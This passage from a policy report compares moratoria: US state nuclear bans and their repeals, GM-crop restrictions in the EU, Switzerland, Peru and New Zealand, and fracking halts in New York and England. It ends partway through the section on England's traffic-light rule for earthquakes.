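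| West Virginia | 1996 | A disposal facility in operation for 24 months; economic feasibility | Repealed in 2022 |
| Connecticut | By 2006 | A federally approved disposal technology | Partly lifted: existing plant exempt since 2022, towns may opt in since 2025 |
| Maine | By 2006 | An approved technology and a facility with enough room; approval by voters | In force |
| Vermont | By 2006 | Approval by the legislature | In force |

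The sixteen states are those listed in the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Other lists differ in length, mainly because their compilers disagree about partial restrictions. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, counts eight states with moratoria and treats Connecticut and New York as partial cases. DSIRE's *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026), from a database of state energy policies, includes both, for a total of ten. Another institute page, *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*, also lists New Jersey as a partial case, because developers there must still show how they will handle the waste. Lovell described laws in twenty states, partly because he included limits on what utilities may charge customers for a nuclear plant.

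Some differences are due to the date of the source. The R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* lists twelve states because it still includes Illinois and New Jersey.

### Whether the bans kept reactors from being built

In 2023 and 2024, Georgia Power and its partners completed two reactors at the Vogtle plant. They were the first built in the United States in more than 30 years, according to the Department of Energy. State moratoria cannot explain most of that gap, because utilities also stopped building in the 34 states that never appeared on the department's list of moratoria.

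American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for decades. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than they had planned for, and construction costs and interest rates rose. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC imposed new safety requirements that forced builders to change plants already under construction. Much of the effect of licensing appeared as higher costs, so nobody can cleanly separate licensing from cost as a cause.

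California and at least four other states in the table had acted before the Three Mile Island accident, although the Nuclear Energy Institute presents the accident as a main cause of the moratoria. The institute's other explanation, that states wanted to limit their exposure to failing projects, fits the dates better. If that explanation is right, nuclear power's financial trouble partly caused the moratoria.

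California has the best evidence that a moratorium stopped nuclear projects. PG&E had spent at least $10 million on a proposed plant before filing the first notice with the state, and such projects took 12 to 14 years to plan. The trial court found that the state's laws had made further investment "an unreasonable risk", and that the utilities would revive their plans if the court struck the laws down. San Diego Gas & Electric abandoned its proposed Sundesert plant in 1978. An engineer who lost his job when a nuclear project was abandoned challenged the moratorium in a related case.

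The utilities later weakened this evidence by telling the Supreme Court that they would not try to build again unless the courts also largely invalidated California's system for certifying power plants. The justices thought California's lawyers read too much into that statement, since a demand for information discourages a builder less than a ban does. Still, the statement suggests that the utilities might not have built a reactor even if they had won the case.

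Observers in 1983 also disagreed about the bans' effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* reported that the ruling could bring the industry "to a virtual standstill". Six days after the decision, the New York Times ran the headline "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban" (cited in a law-journal comment, *States in Energy Regulation*, 1983). The second view was closer to the truth, because new orders had already stopped.

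States that lifted their bans have not quickly gained reactors. Kentucky repealed its moratorium in 2017, and its legislature then considered no nuclear bills for years, according to *State Nuclear Policies* (2025) from GAIN, a federal program that supports nuclear developers. No company appears to have begun building a reactor in any of the six states. The federal government's two main demonstration projects for advanced reactors are in Wyoming and Texas, which are not among the sixteen states.

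Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council said in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no utility or independent producer in the state had "the slightest interest" in more reactors at their current cost. Cavanagh, who worked on California's brief in 1983, is not a neutral source. Southern California Edison and an association of the region's publicly owned utilities supported a 2026 bill to study new nuclear plants, and the association complained that the state's restrictions prevented companies from developing and demonstrating advanced reactors. Their support for a study does not show that they would pay for a plant.

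Nationally, the moratoria were probably a minor cause of the gap. In California they may have prevented a plant or two that utilities were planning in the 1970s, although rising costs might have killed those projects anyway. The bans also lasted partly because few companies wanted to build plants, so few had a reason to spend money on getting the bans lifted.

### How six states lifted their bans

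In 2009 the nuclear industry tried to overturn restrictions in six states and failed in all of them, according to an anti-nuclear group quoted in Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*. In Minnesota the House voted 70 to 62 to keep the ban. Representative Frank Hornstein argued that "we haven't solved the issue of waste", although Minnesota's statute contains no waste condition, so it would still forbid new plants if a repository opened.

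Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its moratorium, in 2016, five years after Congress stopped funding Yucca Mountain, so all six repeals came after the federal repository program had stalled. Legislators had new reasons to want reactors. By 2021 some states wanted carbon-free electricity and jobs for towns that were losing coal plants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021). By 2026 they were also worried about demand from data centers.

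In 2017, Kentucky's legislators replaced the requirement for a means of permanent disposal with a requirement for a plan to store the waste. Montana removed its requirements, including the statewide vote, in 2021, and West Virginia repealed its law in 2022.

Illinois took longer to end its 1987 moratorium. The legislature voted for repeal in 2023, but Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed the bill, objecting that it defined advanced reactors so broadly that it could let companies build large conventional plants. That December he signed a narrower law allowing reactors of up to 300 megawatts, less than a third of the capacity of a typical large reactor. In January 2026 he signed a full repeal and ordered the state to seek at least two gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, with construction expected to begin by 2033.

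New Jersey changed its waste condition for new nuclear plants on April 8, 2026. The old law required a disposal method that met federal standards, and Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) reports that no applicant could satisfy that requirement. Under the new law, the state's environmental commissioner may approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and complies with NRC rules. Developers can meet this condition themselves, using the same pools and casks as existing plants.

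### California keeps its condition and orders a study

California legislators tried several times to change the 1976 law during the 2025–2026 session. One bill died in January 2026 without a hearing, and another failed in committee in April. A third, AB 2647 by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, originally exempted new reactors whose designs the NRC had licensed. The American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* explained that the bill's definition included large reactors as well as small new designs.

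On April 16, four days before the first committee hearing, Calderon's bill became a proposal for a study. Opponents celebrated the original bill's failure, according to the Davis Vanguard, a California news site. The Assembly approved the final version by 71 votes to 1 in August, and the governor signed it on September 30, according to *AB 2647* (2026) from GovBuddy, a legislation tracker.

The moratorium remains in force. The Energy Commission must report by January 1, 2028, on whether new nuclear plants could meet the state's needs at a reasonable cost, and must recommend changes to the moratorium. The law requiring this report also lets state agencies include nuclear power in their planning despite the ban. Calderon said that in 2021 the agencies accepted nuclear power as clean energy but left it out of their models because of the moratorium. California therefore had no official estimate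 of what it was giving up, even though the 1976 law did not forbid making one.

Opponents have several reasons for keeping the condition. Haakon Williams, who directs the antinuclear group Committee to Bridge the Gap, told the Davis Vanguard that the country is "hardly any closer" to disposing of spent fuel than it was in 1976. Communities near the closed plants at San Onofre and Humboldt Bay still have tons of it. Anyone who believed in 1976 that a state should not create such waste before it has somewhere to put it can reasonably believe the same today, however long the wait has been.

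Opponents also make the economic case that California used in court. They argue that nobody can calculate the full cost of a plant, including guarding the waste for as long as it is dangerous, until there is a way to dispose of that waste. They put Vogtle's cost at $32 billion and argue that geothermal energy and renewable power with batteries would be cheaper and faster to build. These are strong reasons for a utility not to order a reactor but weaker reasons for a ban, because the state's utilities commission can already reject a plant that costs too much.

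A newer objection concerns federal safety oversight. Williams said it was hard to "imagine a worse time" to allow new reactors, after hundreds of employees had left the NRC and the Trump administration had pressed the agency to approve designs faster. This may be the most urgent worry for people who live near a proposed site. But under the 1983 ruling, California could not defend a moratorium on safety grounds, and a waste repository would not address concerns about oversight.

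California's legislature has been more flexible about existing reactors. In 2022 it allowed Diablo Canyon to run for up to five years past its planned closing dates of 2024 and 2025, so the plant will keep producing spent fuel even though there is no permanent repository for it.

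## Genetically modified crops in Europe, Switzerland, Peru and New Zealand

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. American farmers began growing GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. Most GM crops planted since then survive a weedkiller, make a protein that kills insect pests, or both.

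The European Union stopped approving GM crops in 1998 and started again in 2004 without passing a ban. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium in 2005, and parliament has extended it five times. Peru has lengthened a ten-year moratorium to twenty-four years. New Zealand let a two-year moratorium expire in 2003, but no farmer there appears to have grown a GM crop commercially since.

### How European governments stopped approvals

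Under the EU's 1990 law on GM organisms, a company applied to the authorities of one member country for approval of a GM product. If they supported the application and another country objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted its scientists and put a draft decision to the national governments. Approval needed a qualified majority, which in the late 1990s meant 62 of 87 votes, with larger countries having more votes. If the governments could not reach a decision, the Commission could approve the product on its own.

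The last approvals before the freeze came in 1998. In June 1999, the environment ministers agreed on a revision of the law. At the same meeting, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, a note from the American Society of International Law, partly attributes the freeze to this declaration.

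Together the five countries had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to stop a draft from getting a qualified majority. The Commission could still have allowed approvals by using its power to break a deadlock, but it did not. Overruling governments on food safety would have been unpopular. In 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease").

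The halt was a de facto moratorium that no one formally adopted, and the EU later denied that it had existed. InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, attributes the halt to acts and omissions by the five countries "and/or" the Commission.

The five governments had nevertheless set a condition for ending the moratorium, and the EU met it. A new approval law took effect in 2002. Two regulations that applied from April 2004 required companies to label food and feed made from GM crops and to record where the material came from. In May 2004 the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweet corn for food after ministers deadlocked on it. Unlike California with its nuclear waste condition, the European governments could help write the rules they were waiting for.

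### The World Trade Organization ruling of 2006

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They asked for a panel in August 2003, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, and complained of a moratorium that had begun in October 1998. The panel reported in September 2006. It dated the freeze from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The National Agricultural Law Center dates the start to October 1998, but it also reports that the panel relied heavily on the five governments' declaration of June 1999.

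The panel found that the freeze had caused "undue delay", which breaks the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The US Trade Representative reported that the panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The panel also ruled against national bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg on products the EU had already approved. According to IISD, a sustainable development research institute, those governments had not provided enough scientific evidence of risk.

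The panel never decided whether GM crops were safe. WTO members must base health and environmental restrictions on a risk assessment, but the panel classified the freeze as a decision about procedure, so that requirement did not apply. It faulted the EU's general freeze only for taking too long. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, which covers the interim report from the critics' side, stresses that a country could still adopt strict rules or refuse a GM crop. A WTO member could thus lawfully reject a GM crop after a proper assessment, but could not leave the application undecided.

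*Cut and dried?*, published by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, defended the freeze. It argued that the delay gave the EU time to write important rules, and that traceability had become essential to European food safety after BSE. The EU did go on to introduce the rules, which supports the argument. But it could have kept assessing applications under the old law in the meantime, and the panel did not accept the wait for new legislation as an excuse.

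The ruling came too late to end the freeze. The EU argued that the case was moot because any moratorium was over, and the trade-law comment *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006) considered the panel's answer to that argument the weaker part of its ruling. The national bans lasted longer. In 2005 the Commission tried to make several countries lift theirs, but ministers rejected the proposal by a qualified majority. They did so again for Austria and Hungary in 2009, more than two years after the panel had found such bans unlawful.

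The United States also told the panel that the freeze had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM trade and research, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Exporters that want to sell to Europe have a reason to stay GM-free, but the United States was arguing its own case, and countries such as Peru had their own reasons.

### Approvals without a majority, and one crop in the fields

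After 2004 the national governments almost never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM product. When they deadlocked, the Commission usually approved imports itself, so European livestock now eat large amounts of imported GM soy and maize. The Commission was much more reluctant to approve GM crops for cultivation in Europe.

In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied for approval to grow TC1507, an insect-resistant maize, in the EU. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers discussed the crop in February 2014, 19 of 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. The Commission was then supposed to approve the maize but did not. A second de facto moratorium, which covered only cultivation, outlasted the first.

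The Commission did approve one crop for cultivation in this period, BASF's Amflora potato, which makes starch for industrial use. It approved the potato in 2010, and BASF stopped selling it in Europe two years later because too few farmers, consumers and politicians accepted GM crops.

That leaves MON810, a maize that makes a protein lethal to the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the stalks. The EU approved it in 1998, just before the freeze. Monsanto applied to renew the approval in 2007 and was still waiting for a decision more than fifteen years later, but the law allows farmers to keep planting it in the meantime. The same inaction blocks TC1507, because farmers can't plant a new crop until the EU approves it. In 2023 farmers grew MON810 on roughly 50,000 hectares, less than 1% of the EU's maize land. Nearly all of it was in Spain, where the corn borer does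 serious damage.

In 2015 the EU tried to end the deadlock by letting each country opt out of growing a GM crop. A government could cite farm policy, land use or the economic effect on other growers, and no longer had to claim that the crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries opted out for their whole territory by the first deadline that October, and Belgium's Walloon region and three parts of the United Kingdom opted out for theirs. The seed companies could have objected but did not.

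Supporters of the law hoped that governments able to ban GM cultivation in their own countries would stop voting against EU approval. The votes hardly changed, and the EU has not approved a new GM crop for cultivation since. But the law gave opposing governments a stronger legal position. The WTO panel had faulted national bans for lacking scientific evidence, and EU law now let governments ban cultivation on grounds that did not require such evidence.

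### Gene-edited plants

Breeders have meanwhile gained tools that change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place. The best known is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) repeats Doudna's comparison of CRISPR to a surgical scalpel, while others have likened the older methods to a blacksmith's hammer. A gene-edited plant need not contain DNA from another species, so it was unclear whether the EU's GM rules applied.

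In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU's rules on GM crops also cover gene-edited crops. The rules exempt older methods of causing mutations, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and select useful plants from the random results. The court limited that exemption to methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full GM approval, even though plants with many random, unexamined changes were exempt. The ruling followed the law's distinction between familiar and new methods, but many plant scientists thought that distinction was a poor guide to risk.

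According to the European Commission, national governments asked for a study in 2019, received it in 2021 and got a proposed law in July 2023. The governments could not agree on a formal position until April 21, 2026. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia then voted against the law, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026). Critics at Inf'OGM calculated in *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) that the 18 supporting countries had 66.59% of the EU's population. The law needed 65%, so Portugal alone, with about 2.4%, could have blocked it by withdrawing its support.

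All five governments behind the 1999 declaration were on the winning side. France had only recently changed its position, according to Inf'OGM. The European Parliament approved the text on June 17 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026).

The law came into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then gene-edited plants remain under the old rules, and the Commission still has to write the detailed procedures. Even if the Commission meets the deadline, the law will start to apply ten years after the court ruling it replaces.

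The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes how the new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have checked that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from most GM rules. All other gene-edited plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorization. Tolerating herbicides or making a known insecticide, the two traits that made GM crops a commercial success elsewhere, disqualifies a plant from category 1, however small the change.

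Countries may still ban growing category 2 plants, but not category 1 plants. Organic farmers may use neither. Companies must label category 1 seed, but food made from the crop needs no label. Austria objected that the lack of a food label takes away consumers' choice, and that the organic ban would be expensive to follow because farmers cannot tell which animal feed contains the plants. Austria also said that selling these plants without a risk assessment breaches the precautionary principle.

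Hungary argued that the categories depend on the number and type of DNA changes instead of on the plant's new traits and their risks. It would assess every gene-edited plant case by case. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026), from a research institute that favors the technology, also argues that regulators should look at the product instead of the method, but it would have them treat all gene-edited plants, and older GM crops, like conventional ones.

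Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that the reform does not benefit older GM crops or gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms. The EU has exempted one group of plants from its restrictions, and the deadlock over the rest can continue.

### Switzerland's five extensions

On November 27, 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters and every canton approved an initiative for GM-free farming, which put a five-year ban on growing GM crops into the constitution. Field trials and imports stayed legal. Switzerland has authorized one GM soybean and three kinds of GM maize as food or feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the SECB, the country's expert committee on biosafety.

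| New end date | Parliament's decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 2010 | Time for scientific research |
| End of 2017 | 2013 | Part of a farm policy built on quality |
| End of 2021 | 2017 | Time for rules to protect GM-free farms and consumer choice |
| End of 2025 | 2022 | Time to decide how to treat gene editing and to study coexistence and liability |
| End of 2030 | 2025 | No law on new breeding methods was ready |

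The Swiss government began planning the first extension in May 2008, halfway through the original term. The Federal Council's release *GMO-free agriculture* said that three more years would "win time" to develop the science. The extension moved the ban from the constitution into an ordinary statute. This made the moratorium weaker in legal form but easier to renew, because parliament could now extend it without asking the voters.

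The third extension was meant to give officials time to write rules for growing GM and GM-free crops in the same country. *Legal bases and requirements*, from the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment (FOEN), records that the government proposed in June 2016 to concentrate GM crops in designated areas. Parliament extended the moratorium and rejected those rules. Four years later, legislators again cited the lack of coexistence rules as a reason to wait, although they had rejected the proposed rules themselves.

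When the Swiss parliament extended the moratorium for the fourth time, it explicitly included gene-edited plants and gave the government until mid-2024 to propose a way to approve them according to risk. The government missed that date. In 2024 it planned to send parliament a bill in early 2026, Swissinfo reported, but the moratorium would lapse at the end of 2025. A parliamentary committee proposed extending it by two years, the government asked for five, and parliament agreed to five. The lower house voted 153 to 42 for the extension, and the upper house passed it unopposed with two abstentions, according to Swissinfo.

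The last extension was meant to prevent a "legal vacuum". Switzerland did lack rules on the distance between GM and other fields. But even without the moratorium, Swiss law would have required a federal license for each GM crop before anyone could plant it.

The moratorium's supporters won all five votes, with growing ease. Lawmakers debated each extension, and the moratorium lasted because most of them wanted it. They may well have represented their voters. Still, the moratorium has hardened, and each extension after the first was at least as long as the one before.

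Opponents of gene technology also tried to put stronger protections in the constitution. Their popular initiative failed in 2026 with 96,200 valid signatures, 3,800 fewer than required. The organizers dispute the count and have filed a criminal complaint, according to SRF's *Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative*.

### What the Swiss research program found

The research that justified the first extension was National Research Program 59. The government gave the Swiss National Science Foundation 12 million francs for it, and scientists in about thirty projects studied the environmental effects and economics of GM plants, as well as the law and public opinion. They reported in August 2012.

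In the central experiment, researchers grew genetically modified wheat outdoors near Zurich and Lausanne from 2008 to 2010. They had given it an extra gene from another wheat variety to protect it against powdery mildew, a fungal disease. Activists damaged the Zurich plots in the first summer, and the researchers continued the experiment with fences and guards.

In the greenhouse, with mildew present, the modified plants produced about twice as many seeds as ordinary ones. In the field, some of the modified lines yielded up to 56% less than their unmodified relatives and caught far more ergot, another fungal disease. Greenhouse tests would not have revealed this, so the result is a good argument for field trials, but it is a weaker one for a moratorium because a breeder would have discarded those lines.

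The researchers found no harm to soil life or useful insects that they could attribute to genetic modification itself, and they reached the same conclusion after reviewing more than a thousand earlier studies. Researchers on other projects calculated that GM and GM-free farms could operate side by side at moderate cost if neighboring farmers coordinated their planting. In one test, researchers sold bread at market stalls, clearly labeled as made with organic, conventional or GM maize. Many shoppers bought the GM bread, although opinion polls had given little reason to expect this.

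The economists, however, expected the GM crops then on sale to bring Swiss farmers little profit, because companies had designed them for large farms with different pests.

Within months parliament agreed to the second extension. The program had answered its assigned question about environmental harm, and its findings did not support a general ban. The findings did not change the law, because safety was no longer, and may never have been, the main reason most legislators wanted a ban. Legislators could also cite the program's finding that GM crops offered Swiss farmers little, and argue that the country would lose little by waiting.

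### Peru's moratorium to 2035

Peru's congress adopted a ten-year moratorium in 2011, after farmers' groups and well-known chefs protested against a decree that would have opened the way to GM crops. The moratorium bars the import or production of living GM organisms for release into the environment. It exempts contained laboratory research, medicines, and imports for food and feed, including the GM maize fed to Peruvian chickens.

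Peru had a more specific reason than the Europeans, which was to protect its native crops. Andean farmers domesticated the potato and still grow thousands of native varieties, along with dozens of native types of maize. Pollen from a GM crop can fertilize related plants nearby, and maize crosses especially easily. The government was to use the ten years to build laboratories, train inspectors and map native crops and their wild relatives, so it could judge what a GM crop might affect.

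The environment ministry produced many of these surveys. In January 2021, eleven months before the moratorium would have expired, Peru extended it to the end of 2035, making the extension longer than the original term. The law had listed work for officials to do during the moratorium but had not made ending it conditional on that work, so progress on the surveys gave seed companies no right to apply.

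### New Zealand's moratorium expires

In 2000 New Zealand's government appointed a royal commission on genetic modification, which received more than 10,000 public submissions. The commission recommended in 2001 that the country keep its options open and proceed with caution. The government responded with a two-year bar on applications to release GM organisms, so that officials could study the remaining questions, such as who should pay if a GM crop caused harm.

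Thousands of people marched in Auckland in 2003 to keep the moratorium, and the Green Party had made its support for the government conditional on extending it. The government did not give way, and the moratorium ended as scheduled on October 29. As in Switzerland, the moratorium would expire unless parliament extended it, but in New Zealand a majority in parliament wanted it to expire and did not have to act.

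New Zealand's regulator has since allowed the release of a few GM vaccines and medical treatments and permitted field tests of onions, pine trees and other plants under strict containment. It appears never to have approved a GM crop for ordinary farming. AgResearch, a state-owned research institute, developed a GM ryegrass meant to feed livestock better and took it to the United States for field trials because the rules at home made them too difficult.

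Several obstacles remained after New Zealand's moratorium ended. An applicant must pay for an expensive public process with an uncertain result, and the minister can take over the decision. Some regional councils restrict GM crops in their own plans. Many exporters of milk, meat and fruit also fear that GM crops would harm the country's reputation among foreign buyers. The local seed market is so small that a company has little reason to spend years on an application. In December 2024 the government introduced a bill that would match the checks to the risk, but New Zealand First, one of the governing parties, objected that it was too permissive.

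New Zealand shows that legally ending a moratorium may change little. It also makes the effect of the other moratoria harder to judge, because the lack of applications there could mean that nobody wanted to grow GM crops or that the remaining rules discouraged those who did. Companies had dozens of applications waiting when the EU froze approvals, so the freeze clearly had an effect there. In Switzerland, the economists' findings suggest that few farmers would have planted the crops available in 2012.

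### The case for renewal and the scientists' objections

Supporters of renewal cite consumer preferences. The Swiss moratorium began with a popular vote, and large majorities in many European countries have told pollsters that they distrust GM food. Swiss and EU retailers may sell approved GM food if they label it, but they stock almost none, though the label itself may put some buyers off. This suggests that consumers can avoid GM food without a ban on cultivation, and that the ban costs farmers less than its critics claim, because farmers would have trouble selling GM crops.

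GM-free produce can also sell for more, which gives producers who earn the premium an interest in keeping the ban. VLOG, the trade association behind Germany's "Ohne Gentechnik" (GM-free) label, welcomed the Swiss extension to 2025 because it "creates security in the cross-border trade of Swiss specialties". If no farm in a country grows GM crops, producers save most of the cost of testing and of keeping GM and GM-free harvests apart.

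Organic farmers can lose their certification because of pollen from a neighbor's GM crop, as happened to some maize growers in Aragon and Catalonia, Spain. The Swiss researchers thought that planning and distance between fields could solve most of this problem. Pollen also matters much less for potatoes than for maize, because farmers grow potatoes from tubers. Concern about coexistence is therefore a good reason for crop-specific rules and compensation, but a weaker one for banning every GM crop.

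Peru has a stronger case for a moratorium than the others because the possible loss is harder to reverse. A gene is hard to remove once it has spread through thousands of small fields where farmers save their own seed. Critics reply that conventional hybrid maize also spreads its genes into native varieties, and that the harm depends on what the added gene does. That argument supports reviewing each crop separately, which Peru could do using its own surveys.

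The scientific academies object mainly to judging crops by the method that produced them. The European academies' joint council argued in 2013 that regulators should assess the new trait, and the Swiss academies concluded the same year that there was no scientific reason for a general moratorium. In 2016 the U.S. National Academies found no convincing evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They also found no sign that GM crops had made national yields grow faster, which disappointed the technology's advocates.

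These findings undermine the safety case for a moratorium, but they do not settle whether a country may keep GM crops out of its fields because its people dislike them or its exporters profit from their absence. Someone who thinks a majority may decide this can accept the academies' reports in full and still vote to renew the moratorium. How much farmers give up depends on the crops available. Swiss farmers gave up little when the alternative was maize designed for conditions in Iowa. They would give up more if breeders offered a potato that resisted late blight, a disease against which they spray fungicide many times each summer. Swiss government researchers have been testing such potatoes in the field since 2015.

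## Fracking in New York and the United Kingdom

In July 2008 the governor of New York ordered an environmental study of a new form of fracking for natural gas, and officials issued no permits for it during the study. They banned the method in 2015, and legislators wrote the ban into law in 2020. In England, where the main worry was earthquakes, fracking has stopped three times since 2011, and governments have twice allowed it again. The British government introduced a bill in November 2026 to make much of the current halt permanent.

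Shale holds gas in tiny pores that barely connect, so little of it flows into an ordinary well. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a crew drills a mile or more down, usually turns the drill sideways through the shale, and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. The sand props the cracks open, and the gas flows up the well. Some of the water also returns to the surface, with salt and radioactive material from the rock. Companies had fractured wells with small amounts of water for decades, but the high-volume method uses millions of gallons per well. New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (NYSDEC) had reviewed gas drilling in 1992. According to its *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015), the high-volume method had significant new effects that the 1992 review did not cover.

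### New York's open-ended review

The Marcellus Shale, one of the largest gas deposits in the United States, extends from Pennsylvania into the Southern Tier, the New York counties along the state border. Companies were already leasing land there when Governor David Paterson told NYSDEC to update its 1992 review. Until the update was finished, anyone who wanted a permit for high-volume fracking had to produce their own full environmental study. *Global Traditional Energy Resources*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, dates a de facto moratorium from the year of Paterson's instruction.

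Paterson could have withdrawn his instruction at any time, and NYSDEC could have ended the halt by finishing its work. In 2010 legislators passed a bill to suspend permits until May 15, 2011. Paterson vetoed it because it also covered conventional wells, and issued an executive order that put high-volume fracking on hold until a revised study was complete. The bill's moratorium would have expired within six months, but the review lasted another four and a half years.

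For a while NYSDEC seemed to be moving toward approval. In 2011, under Governor Andrew Cuomo, it published a draft that would have allowed drilling on most of the shale, but not in the areas that supply water to New York City and Syracuse. The draft drew tens of thousands of comments, many about health, and in September 2012 NYSDEC's commissioner, Joe Martens, asked the state health department to examine those concerns. A landowners' coalition and the trustee of a bankrupt gas company later sued to force a decision, but a judge dismissed their cases in July 2014, leaving those who wanted to drill with no refusal to appeal and no date for a decision.

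### What the health review concluded

The health department published its review on December 17, 2014. Its staff read the published research, consulted outside experts and spoke to officials in states that allowed fracking, but did not study patients themselves. They listed possible harms, including breathing problems from polluted air, methane and chemicals in drinking water, spills, earthquakes, and the noise and traffic of a drilling boom. They found that the existing studies were mostly too limited to establish how often these harms occurred or how well regulation prevented them.

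The reviewers concluded that scientists did not know enough to determine fracking's risk or to tell whether the state could manage it. They did not conclude that fracking was making people ill at any particular rate. Howard Zucker, the acting health commissioner, said it would be "reckless to proceed" until researchers had done more authoritative work, according to Babst Calland's *New York Will Prohibit Hydraulic Fracturing for Shale Gas Development*. Legislative Gazette's *Stakeholders weigh in on fracking decision* (2014) reports that he had also asked himself whether he would live in a community that allowed fracking, and decided he would not.

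This standard put the burden of proof on the industry, as the FAA had done with sonic booms. The reviewers acknowledged that absolute certainty was unlikely ever to be reached, but they did not specify how much evidence would be enough. A lack of good studies therefore had the same effect as proof of harm. A legal analysis in National Law Review criticized the ban for resting on "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk".

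The reviewers had a reasonable defense. People who live beside a well cannot easily avoid its fumes, and polluted groundwater can take decades to recover, while the gas would still be in the rock after a delay. The state as a whole lost little by waiting, provided that somebody would act on reassuring evidence if it came.

### From a finding to a statute

*Fracking Report Concludes More Health Studies Are Needed* (Fazio and Strell, 2015) points out that the health department had no power to regulate or prohibit fracking. NYSDEC had that power, and its *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014) announced on the day of the health report that Martens would use it. He issued the formal findings in June 2015. Earthjustice's *It’s Official* quotes NYSDEC's choice of the "No Action alternative", which in practice meant refusing every permit.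 New York was the first state with large gas resources to ban fracking.

Lifting the restriction was now harder than it had been in 2008. A new commissioner would have had to reopen the environmental study, justify a different conclusion, take public comments and defend the new findings in court. The Sierra Club, which supported the ban, expected these "thorny legal conditions" to protect it, but conceded that any ban in New York was often only as strong as "the prevailing political temperament". The governor appoints the commissioner, so a governor who favored drilling could have started the process without the legislature.

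Senator Jen Metzger wanted to close that route. According to the New York State Senate's *Senator Metzger Introduces Legislation to Codify New York's Fracking Ban* (2019), her bill would give a regulatory decision "the permanence of law". Legislators put a ban into the state budget, which Cuomo signed on April 3, 2020. Since then, allowing high-volume fracking has required a majority in both houses and the governor's signature.

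The legislature also removed the condition for lifting the ban. The health department had recommended waiting until scientists could determine the risk, but the statute forbids the permits outright, so no official has to reconsider the ban even if later research is reassuring. But according to *Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York*, the same law put fracking with gelled propane, a less familiar method, under a moratorium only until NYSDEC completes an analysis of it.

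The 2020 ban applied to wells fractured with at least 300,000 gallons of water. In 2023 the company Southern Tier Solutions offered leases to thousands of landowners near the Pennsylvania border, planning to fracture the shale with carbon dioxide instead. The legislature voted in March 2024 to ban that method too, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December. The state had begun with a study in 2008, but this time legislators passed a ban without one.

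### The traffic-light rule in Lancashire

In April and May 2011 the company Cuadrilla caused earthquakes of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 while fracturing a shale gas well at Preese Hall, near Blackpool in northwest England. Fluid had reached a fault that nobody had identified, and the added pressure let the fault slip. Work stopped for about a year and a half. In December 2012 the government allowed fracking to resume under a traffic-light rule.

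Operators had to monitor tremors as they pumped. They could continue normally below magnitude 0, had to proceed with caution between 0 and 0.5, and had to stop for at least 18 hours at 0.5 or above. Magnitudes can be negative because the scale is logarithmic, and each whole step means ten times as much ground movement. People rarely feel an earthquake below about magnitude 1.5, and regulators in parts of western Canada did not stop work until magnitude 4. The British limit was so low because the government's advisers hoped that small tremors would give warning of larger ones.

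This rule had an exit condition that could be measured with a seismometer, and each pause could end the next day, but the industry still found the rule unworkable. Cuadrilla began fracturing a well at Preston New Road, a few miles from Preese Hall, in October 2018. Tremors interrupted the work so often that the company fully fractured only two of 41 planned sections. Natascha Engel, the government's commissioner for shale gas, resigned in April 2019 and called the limit a de facto ban.

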